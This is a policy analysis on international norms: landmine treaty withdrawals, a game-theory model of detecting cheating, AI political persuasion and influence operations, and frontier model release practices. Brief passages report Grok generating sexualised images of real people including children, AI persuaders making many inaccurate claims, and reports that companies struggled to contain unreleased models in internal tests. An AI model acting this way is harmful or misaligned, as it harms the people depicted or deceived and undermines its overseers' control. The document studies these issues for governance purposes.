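The landmine treaty's flat ban is very precise, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed several members' circumstances. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Liang (2025) reports in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that they wanted more freedom to choose weapons to defend NATO's eastern border, and that they promised to follow the laws of war. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

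The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, requires members to give six months' notice before leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left in December. Finland left in January 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

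Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty because a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that it could not have foreseen these circumstances when it joined. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS finds this argument hard to sustain because the treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war.

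The remaining members met in Geneva that December and rejected Ukraine's suspension. They expressed only "regret" over the five exits, and New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already said he was "gravely alarmed". Canada regretted the exits but blamed Russia for them. Its response may have been mild partly because it leads the NATO force in Latvia, so its own soldiers might one day fight behind Latvian minefields. The complaint from New Zealand and the Latin American countries is better evidence that the norm survives, because they had little at stake in the dispute.

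The evidence points to a shared threat, rather than imitation, as the reason the five countries left. All five border Russia, if one counts its exclave of Kaliningrad, and no country elsewhere has left. Finland's defence minister said in December 2024 that the country was considering withdrawal, three months before the joint recommendation. ICDS argues that these governments had seen Ukraine's legal predicament and wanted to leave while they lawfully could.

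But the invasion was three years old by then, so it can't explain the timing on its own. Liang notes that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to defending its allies. Lithuania had also just become the first country to leave the treaty against cluster munitions, which showed its neighbours that a European democracy could leave such a treaty. Acting together then made each exit less conspicuous, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, and the country had hosted the treaty negotiations in 1997. The threat from Russia was probably the motive for leaving, and leaving together made it easier. If a country with a different enemy left and cited the European exits, that would be much stronger evidence of imitation.

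Casualty figures are a poor measure of defection from the mine ban treaty. The landmine campaign's annual report, Landmine Monitor 2026, counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most in five years. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, together half the total, and neither country had joined the treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than 50 percent as civilians returned to areas that the war had left full of explosives. The first European withdrawals from the treaty took effect only in the last week of 2025, so they can hardly have affected the count.

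Membership and conduct are more informative. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. Landmine Monitor found new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which never joined, but also by Ukraine, which did. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographical limits on American mine use in the same month as the first exits, so the countries that left are unlikely to face much pressure from their most important ally. Clearance teams still destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

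The norm against mines has eroded but still has considerable force. Estonia told the UN that it was leaving the treaty under "exceptional circumstances", which excuses its own departure without claiming that mines are acceptable in general. But the treaty, like the ban on torture, allows no exceptions, so even a sincere plea for one challenges its central idea.

### When cheating pays

Game theory can show when the fear of losing others' cooperation is enough to deter secret defection. Suppose two countries have each promised to give up some practice, and in every round, say once a year, each decides whether to keep the promise. The model uses these symbols:

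- T (temptation) is a country's payoff in a round when it cheats and the other complies.
- R (reward) is its payoff when both comply.
- P (punishment) is its payoff when neither complies.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value a country puts on a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now. At 0.9, next year's payoff is worth 90 percent as much as this year's.
- k is the number of rounds in which a cheat receives T before the other country detects it.

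T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The payoffs stay the same in every round, and neither country knows of a last round. Each country complies until it detects cheating, after which neither complies again.

A country that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth [T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

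R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k,

and rearranging this gives

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Cooperation then holds if δ is at least 0.5 when detection takes one round, about 0.79 (the cube root of 0.5) when it takes three, and about 0.93 when it takes ten. So if detection is slow, only patient governments will comply.

Now take a government whose δ is only 0.5, and suppose that detection takes three rounds. It will cheat, but any one of these changes would be enough to stop it:

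- detecting the cheating after one round
- cutting T from 5 to about 3.28
- raising R from 3 to 4.5
- lowering P from 1 to −11
- raising δ from 0.5 to about 0.79

The penalty has to be enormous because it arrives three rounds late, so this government gives it only an eighth of its full weight. These numbers depend on the payoffs chosen, but harsher sanctions are generally a poor substitute for quick detection when leaders think mainly about the near future.

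Negotiators can do something to encourage each change. Inspections and prompt incident reports shorten k. A government will find cheating less tempting if it has another way to meet the same need, such as allied troops in place of mines. Benefits reserved for members, such as access to technology, raise R, and sanctions agreed in advance lower P for the violator. Raising δ is harder, especially for a government that fears losing an election or a war, but a lasting institution with regular meetings may help by making future dealings more certain.

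### Where the model fails

In the model, cheating is always detected after exactly three rounds. If the other country instead has a one-in-three chance of catching the cheat in each round, detection still takes three rounds on average, but the required δ falls slightly, to 0.75. False accusations are a bigger problem, because permanent punishment would end cooperation between two countries that had both complied. A real agreement needs a way to check accusations and a way to restore cooperation with a violator that stops cheating.

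Retaliation in kind also makes little sense for a humanitarian rule. Other countries would not punish Latvia by laying mines on their own land, so the penalty has to be something else, such as lost aid or trade. Better detection would not have kept Latvia in the mine ban treaty either, because it left openly. The threat from Russia, which had never joined, made mines more valuable to Latvia whatever the other members did. AI companies similarly point to rivals that never made safety commitments when they weaken their own. In such cases, reducing the need for the forbidden conduct is likely to work better than criticism. For example, a firmer promise of military help might have done more than any diplomatic resolution to keep the Baltic countries in the treaty.

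The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that a country that cheats loses its advantage once others find out. If a year of secret development gave one country a lasting lead, it might be better off even after being caught than if it had complied. In the formula, P for that country would then exceed R, and it would not comply at any δ below 1. To deter it, other countries would have to detect the cheating before the lead formed or be able to take the lead away.

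### Answering reinterpretation and exit

When a government reinterprets a norm, others need to object early and formally, before its interpretation becomes a precedent. Governments, most of them European, objected to Qatar's reservations to the torture convention, and Qatar later withdrew them, perhaps because of the objections. Objections are less effective when the objectors helped with the violation. European criticism of American interrogation carried less weight once investigators found that Poland and Romania had hosted secret prisons.

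Negotiators usually give exit clauses too little thought. The landmine treaty bars countries from leaving during a war, which kept Ukraine formally bound but also gave nearby countries that feared war a reason to leave before one started. A clause allowing temporary suspension might have kept those five countries in. But it would also have allowed mines in the wars the treaty was written for, so the negotiators were probably right to leave it out.

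A longer notice period is a more promising change, because six months gave the other members little time to offer Finland or Poland an alternative to mines. The treaty's requirement that a departing member explain its reasons is also worth copying, because the explanation shows whether the government rejects the norm or claims an emergency. An AI agreement could also require members to keep reporting incidents throughout the notice period, so that a government could not stop reporting as soon as it announced its exit.

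## Judging the prospects of a norm against AI-enabled manipulation

Most governments say they oppose the manipulation of their citizens, but they define manipulation differently. Some worry about foreign agents who pose as local voters, while others would include any foreign broadcast that criticises them. A campaign for a norm has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion and decide whose manipulation the norm should cover.

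### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A chatbot that says it works for a candidate and gives accurate reasons to vote for her therefore does not manipulate anyone, even if it persuades half the people it talks to. This definition suits a norm because investigators can prove concealment without measuring its effect.

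A ban on all concealment would go too far, since dissidents often have to write under false names. Governments and companies have no such need to pose as ordinary citizens, so a rule could apply only to them. A ban on concealment would also not cover manipulation that happens in the open, such as a companion chatbot pleading with a lonely user not to log off.

The law that applies to manipulation depends on who does it. Covert foreign influence is a dispute between states, while campaign advertising falls under election law and chatbots that exploit customers fall under consumer law. A norm against foreign interference would therefore not cover domestic political advertising, where the use of AI is already large. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which found 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than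 $137 million before the American elections of November 2026, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Using AI doesn't by itself make an advertisement deceptive, so the total overstates the amount of manipulation.

Some operations combine foreign, commercial and domestic manipulation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and traces it to a technology firm in Istanbul. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts and used census and voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was to generate a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. A rule that bound only governments might not cover the Istanbul firm.

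### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

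The most persuasive standard model moved people by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Instructing the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence had a much larger effect. The researchers estimated that a model combining every effective technique would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed by 26.5 points. They also estimated that nearly 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

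Training also mattered more than size. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. A rule that bound only the leading companies would therefore leave the capability available to many people.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025,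 *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The study tested open persuasion, since participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*).

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage came from the amount of information it could produce. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

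When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changes in attitude are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore influence elections more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting opponents.

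These effects are large for a conversation of ten minutes or so, but the researchers paid people to have it. If one voter in a hundred had a similar conversation, with the effects measured in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the average attitude across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first, and by 0.02 points after several months. Repeated conversations with a chatbot that people use every day could do more, but none of these experiments tested that.

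### What influence operations have achieved

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of operations they have caught, and many rate these operations on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, for material that stayed in one community on one platform, to Category Six, for the widest reach. The table combines cases from Anthropic, from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and from another OpenAI investigation.

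| Operation | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts likely from China, criticising American tariffs | Comments and cartoons, mostly on one platform | One |
| A French advertising agency selling influence to clients | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages | Two |
| The Istanbul firm's Malaysian platform | About a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
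| A fake think tank promoted from Russia | Copied research, a "sovereignty index" and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | Three |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a local radio station | Four |

Most of the material reached few real people. The French agency used AI to write thousands of articles, but hardly anyone read them. The material reached the most real people through radio and television that already had audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a Russian-linked network, where some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none. The difference seems to have been due to the popularity of the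 account that posted them.

This evidence is biased because companies can report only the operations they catch, many of them before launch. The most successful operators may be undetected. An operation's reach also doesn't show its influence, since people can watch a video without believing it.

A fake video in October 2026 reached far more people. It accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and appeared the day after early voting began. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, because no reliable source had yet published a rebuttal.

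The experiments show what AI can do to someone who keeps talking to it, but in the operations, propagandists mostly failed to get anyone's attention. A large effect would require both an audience and sustained conversation, for example through a chatbot that people already trust and that someone has secretly influenced. Covert AI operations therefore probably do only modest harm at present. That makes a campaign for a norm harder to start, because its supporters can point to few victims, but governments also have less to lose by accepting a rule now.

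### What existing rules forbid

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention, a principle of customary international law | Coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself | Most lies, because they leave people free to choose |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in effect since February 2025 | AI that distorts people's behaviour through hidden or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Military and national security uses, and influence whose harm nobody can show |
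| Council of Europe convention on AI | Members must act to stop AI from undermining democratic processes, and protect people's ability to form opinions freely | Any list of forbidden acts, and activities that protect national security |
| China's labelling rules, in effect since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content | Who is behind the content, and why |
| Munich election accord of February 2024 | Companies promised to act against AI fakes of candidates and officials, and against false voting information | Text, penalties and any election after 2024 |

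Non-intervention is the only one of these that binds every government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters such as a country's choice of political system. Changing the count on foreign voting machines would clearly qualify, but a false news story probably would not. Some governments want a broader reading. New Zealand argued in 2020 that a long, coordinated disinformation campaign could be coercive if it seriously undermined a country's response to a pandemic.

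One argument for treating deception as coercion is that a person deceived about the facts may lose control of a decision as surely as a person under threat. But almost any false broadcast could then be an illegal intervention, and the government criticised in the broadcast would be the first to judge whether it was false.

Article 5 is the most detailed ban, but an accuser has to show that the system distorted behaviour and caused significant harm, or was at least reasonably likely to cause it. That may be possible when a chatbot drains a vulnerable customer's savings, but it rarely will be in politics, where even the *Science* experiment needed tens of thousands of participants to measure the effect.

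Labelling laws, such as those adopted by South Korea and the EU, avoid this problem because an unlabelled fake breaks the rule whether or not anyone believes it. But labels may do little to protect the audience. The comparison with debaters and canvassers cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Information about motives seems to work better. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their party. A brief general warning also helps, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Requiring operators to disclose who was behind a message would therefore probably protect people better than only requiring them to disclose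 the use of AI.

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the Munich accord, and a few more joined later. The 2024 elections did not bring the flood of deepfakes that many had predicted. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated. But the accord had no monitoring, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to this. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law institute, found a year later that companies had reported unevenly on their actions. In September 2026 Google and Microsoft each announced new safeguards for the midterms, but their tools still repeated the false claim about Talarico the following month.

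### A UN declaration and the fear of censorship

Canada and the Netherlands launched the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online in 2023, and about thirty governments endorsed it. They promised, among other things, to refrain from state-led disinformation campaigns. The UN secretary-general published principles on information integrity the following year. Some supporters now want the General Assembly to adopt a declaration that covers all members.

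A universal text would attract governments with very different aims. In 1981 the UN General Assembly declared, by 120 votes to 22, that states should abstain from hostile propaganda against one another, with Western democracies voting against. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian countries proposed a code under which states would curb information that undermined other countries' "political, economic and social stability", a description that could cover an uncensored report of a protest.

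A serious objection to any broad norm is that it would help governments justify censorship. In 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army, with sentences of up to fifteen years. A UN declaration against disinformation would let governments with such laws present them as efforts to uphold an international norm.

Democracies can also make bad judgements about manipulation. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok that resembled Russian operations. Journalists then reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for part of it. The court may still have been right that the vote was unfair, but it relied on evidence that was incomplete and partly wrong about who was responsible.

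The US Constitution protects many deliberate lies, so the American government could not enforce a general ban on political falsehoods at home. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much speech, including satire.

The objection is much weaker if a rule covers conduct and identity but not opinions. A promise by governments not to run fake citizen accounts gives officials no power over what real citizens write. Drafting still matters, because a duty to reveal foreign backing can also be abused. Russia and Georgia have used "foreign agent" laws against charities and independent newspapers that receive grants from abroad. The duty should therefore apply to the government that pays for deception, and should not require everyone with foreign ties to register.

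### What governments do when caught

Governments nearly always deny running covert influence operations. Russia, China and Iran reject the accusations, and their operators try to hide. The people behind the Iranian accounts wrote openly to the chatbot about "cognitive warfare" but disguised their work as the views of foreign writers and ordinary citizens. A cultural official wrote in a plan that the aim was "not to be the narrator, but the director".

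The denials are better evidence of a norm than the secrecy, since fake citizens have to be kept secret to be useful, whether or not a norm exists. Not everyone issues denials, though. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind a well-known network of fake accounts, boasted in 2022 of interfering in American elections. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. The Pentagon defended such work in general terms, as a response to other countries' propaganda.

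Objections to manipulation have also become weaker, mainly because of the United States. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign propaganda, and in August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. Officials argued that this work had become a way to censor Americans. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner, accusing them of pressing American companies to suppress speech.

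The change shows in how the public learns about an operation. In October 2024, three federal agencies blamed Russia for a fake video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania, a day after it appeared. Two years later, the public evidence linking the Talarico video to Russia came from a private company, Graphika, and other independent researchers. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that people familiar with American intelligence still judged Russia the most active in online campaigns around the midterms, but they spoke anonymously. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and industry is weakening.

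The closures did not necessarily cause more operations, since Storm-1516 spread a similar false accusation against the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024, when all these offices were open. They more clearly weakened detection and protest. American officials have not said that covert foreign influence is acceptable, so they are disputing how to enforce the norm more than the norm itself. But the United States used to make most of the accusations, and other governments now hear much less criticism from it.

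Some of the work of countering influence operations has moved elsewhere. France's agency for tracking foreign digital interference published a detailed study of 77 Storm-1516 operations in May 2025, and the EU has sanctioned people it links to Russian campaigns. AI companies see operations earlier, at the planning stage, but they can have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, likely from China, that tried to stir up opposition to data centres, which OpenAI needs. But the company also reported that the campaign had found no meaningful audience.

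People banned by one AI company can continue with other tools. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider programme used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models run locally. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also seen blocked users switch to open-source models.

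### The reaction to Grok

Governments responded much faster to another misuse of AI. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that most of the pictures showed women and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

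| Date in January 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers refer the images to prosecutors |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 | X limits some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation |
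| 14–15 | California opens an investigation, and X says Grok will no longer undress photographs of real people |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of its own |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*). The Philippines followed within days. All three restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept its investigation open. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes produce images the restrictions were meant to prevent.

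Governments were mostly applying laws they already had to the same scandal, and many had victims and angry voters of their own, so the speed of their response is weak evidence of a norm cascade. There are some signs that governments influenced each other. Britain reportedly discussed a coordinated response with its allies, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*, and the Philippines imposed its ban straight after its neighbours imposed theirs. The laws that followed are better evidence of a spreading norm. Britain brought into force a new offence of creating such images and promised to outlaw the tools that make them, and EU negotiators agreed in May to add a similar ban to Article 5.

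Hardly anyone defended the images. X warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. Musk said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. He attacked the regulators' motives but did not claim that the practice was acceptable. Even in the United States, where the political system had treated research on disinformation as censorship, the Senate unanimously passed a bill on 13 January letting victims sue the people who make such images.

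Identifiable victims explain much of the difference. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself can take the evidence to the police or a journalist, without having to prove that the picture changed anyone's opinion. A voter who has read fifty posts by fake citizens usually doesn't know they were fake, and couldn't say what harm they did.

But victims alone are not enough to provoke such a strong government reaction. "Nudify" apps had harmed people with similar pictures since 2019, yet governments reacted far less strongly to them than to Grok. With Grok, a single famous company both made the images and published them where everyone could see, so governments knew which company to approach. Regulators also did not have to argue for a new principle, because sexual images of children were already banned.

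### How far the usual steps would take a manipulation norm

There is no international norm against manipulation in general, though denials and complaints suggest a weak one against covert interference in foreign elections. A general ban would fail the questions for a proposed rule because an outsider could not tell from its text who had broken it. Campaigners need a narrower rule, and the table compares four options with the general ban.

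| Possible rule | What an accuser must show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| No realistic AI fakes of real people without disclosure | The person never said or did it, and nothing told the audience so | Good through national laws, fair internationally |
| No false information about when, where or how to vote | The statement contradicts the official rules | Good, but for a small part of the problem |
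| No chatbots designed to exploit children's attachment | The company chose features that keep children hooked | Good through national regulators |
| No AI personas that a government secretly runs in another country | A government controls the accounts | Fair for a text, poor for compliance |
| No AI manipulation in general | The message distorted people's decisions | Poor |

The rule against faking real people comes closest to the Grok case, because a victim can come forward and the fake itself is evidence. South Korea forbids political deepfakes in the ninety days before an election, and Brazil's electoral court has banned them from campaigns. Legislators elsewhere can copy these laws without waiting for a treaty. The rule needs an exception for obvious satire, and it should require disclosure instead of banning every fake, which would also give it a better chance in American courts. Storm-1516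 would ignore the rule, but third parties would find it easier to object to its videos if many countries had already written the rule into law.

False voting information is the easiest falsehood to define, because it can be checked against an official date or address. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. American regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The US Supreme Court has said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting procedures, so a rule against such messages largely avoids the free-speech objection. False voting information is also the form of deception closest to coercion, since someone who turns up on the wrong day can't vote. Diplomats could present the rule in the UN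 cyber talks as an application of the norm on critical infrastructure, which UN experts have already linked to electoral processes. But the rule wouldn't cover most propaganda, which isn't about voting procedures.

Parents are likely to be the most effective promoters of the rule on children. California has required safeguards for companion chatbots since January 2026, and China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 against designs that encourage emotional dependence. The two governments disagree about speech but largely agree about this harm. A coalition could also succeed without every country joining, because each market that requires safe design protects the children in it. The main difficulty is proving what a company intended, because a regulator has to obtain the company's internal documents. The UN's AI dialogue in May 2027 is a natural place to ask for shared minimum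 standards.

The rule on covert state personas addresses the original fear most directly, and it will be the hardest to enforce. The governments that run these operations are the critical states, and few would stop at the request of countries like Canada and the Netherlands. Some of the governments making accusations have also run such operations themselves. A group of democracies would be more convincing if they first promised publicly never to use covert personas abroad, in peacetime or through contractors, and let their parliaments check that they kept the promise. They would probably give up little, since most fake accounts reach few people.

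Detection would remain a problem even then. An operator who releases a fake two days before a vote gets any benefit from it long before investigators can identify the government responsible, and this delay makes breaking the norm worthwhile. AI companies could shorten the delay by sharing evidence with an independent team during election periods, though this would not expose operators who run open-weight models themselves.

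Governments could make quicker progress against the firms that sell influence campaigns. The French agency and the Istanbul company had names, offices and ordinary clients, so their own governments could fine or prosecute them. A promise to outlaw the sale of networks of fake citizens would resemble the convention against bribing foreign officials, which also relies on each country to punish its own companies. It would not stop Russian or Chinese government agencies, but it would remove contractors that help their customers deny involvement.

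## Judging the prospects of norms against dangerous release of AI systems

Norms against dangerous release would restrain the companies that build AI, whereas norms on manipulation would mostly restrain the people who use it. Only a few dozen companies make models anywhere near the frontier, so campaigners know whom to address. But those companies compete, and each largely judges for itself how dangerous its model is and decides who may use it.

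### From internal use to open weights

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Shut the model down, change it and read every log |
| Selected access | Chosen partners | Monitor partners and cut them off |
| Public service, paid or free | Anyone who signs up | Block users, add safeguards or withdraw the model |
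| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Publish warnings or a better version, but not recall the copies |

A developer can take back any kind of access except open weights, as Anthropic showed with its newest models in June 2026. But access given to selected partners is reversible only if they use the model on the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A thief could also post the weights of a model that its developer never meant to share, so a promise to withhold weights offers little protection without good security.

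A model can be dangerous even before the company releases it. Staff often give new models broad access to computers, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and a model can do damage during a test. A rule that applies only from release therefore starts too late to prevent this harm.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions, then the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already built their own copy in August. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, but the episode made developers discuss misuse before publication, in a field where most people published their models immediately.

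The next year OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service, which let it block abusive users and charge for access. Companies could choose this approach out of caution or for profit, so the spread of paid services is weak evidence that they felt obliged to withhold weights.

Anthropic made a more explicit promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing a model that had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (then called Zhipu), promised to set their own danger thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

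The EU's code of practice followed in July 2025. It requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025), so the required standard should rise as the best companies improve their frameworks.

By 2026 companies were withholding models far more capable than GPT-2. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models than their public ones and had struggled to contain them in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely.

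### Have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models and protect weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on these commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

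These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Some signatories also do little model development. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to its promise if they can't tell whether it protects its weights.

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Phrases such as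 "may consider" also make it hard to establish that a company has broken a commitment. Only ten of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had done so.

Some companies have released models without first publishing safety results. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. Google said its launch was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report and said it was not a frontier model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The excuses and the objection suggest that a norm exists, though a weak one, since no company suffered noticeably for its conduct.

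### Safeguards that depend on rivals

At least six companies now compare the risk from their models with that from other companies' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). A company that does this may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model do little good when people can get the same dangerous help from another.

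Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. OpenAI's own wording is narrower. The company said it would relax safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change publicly.

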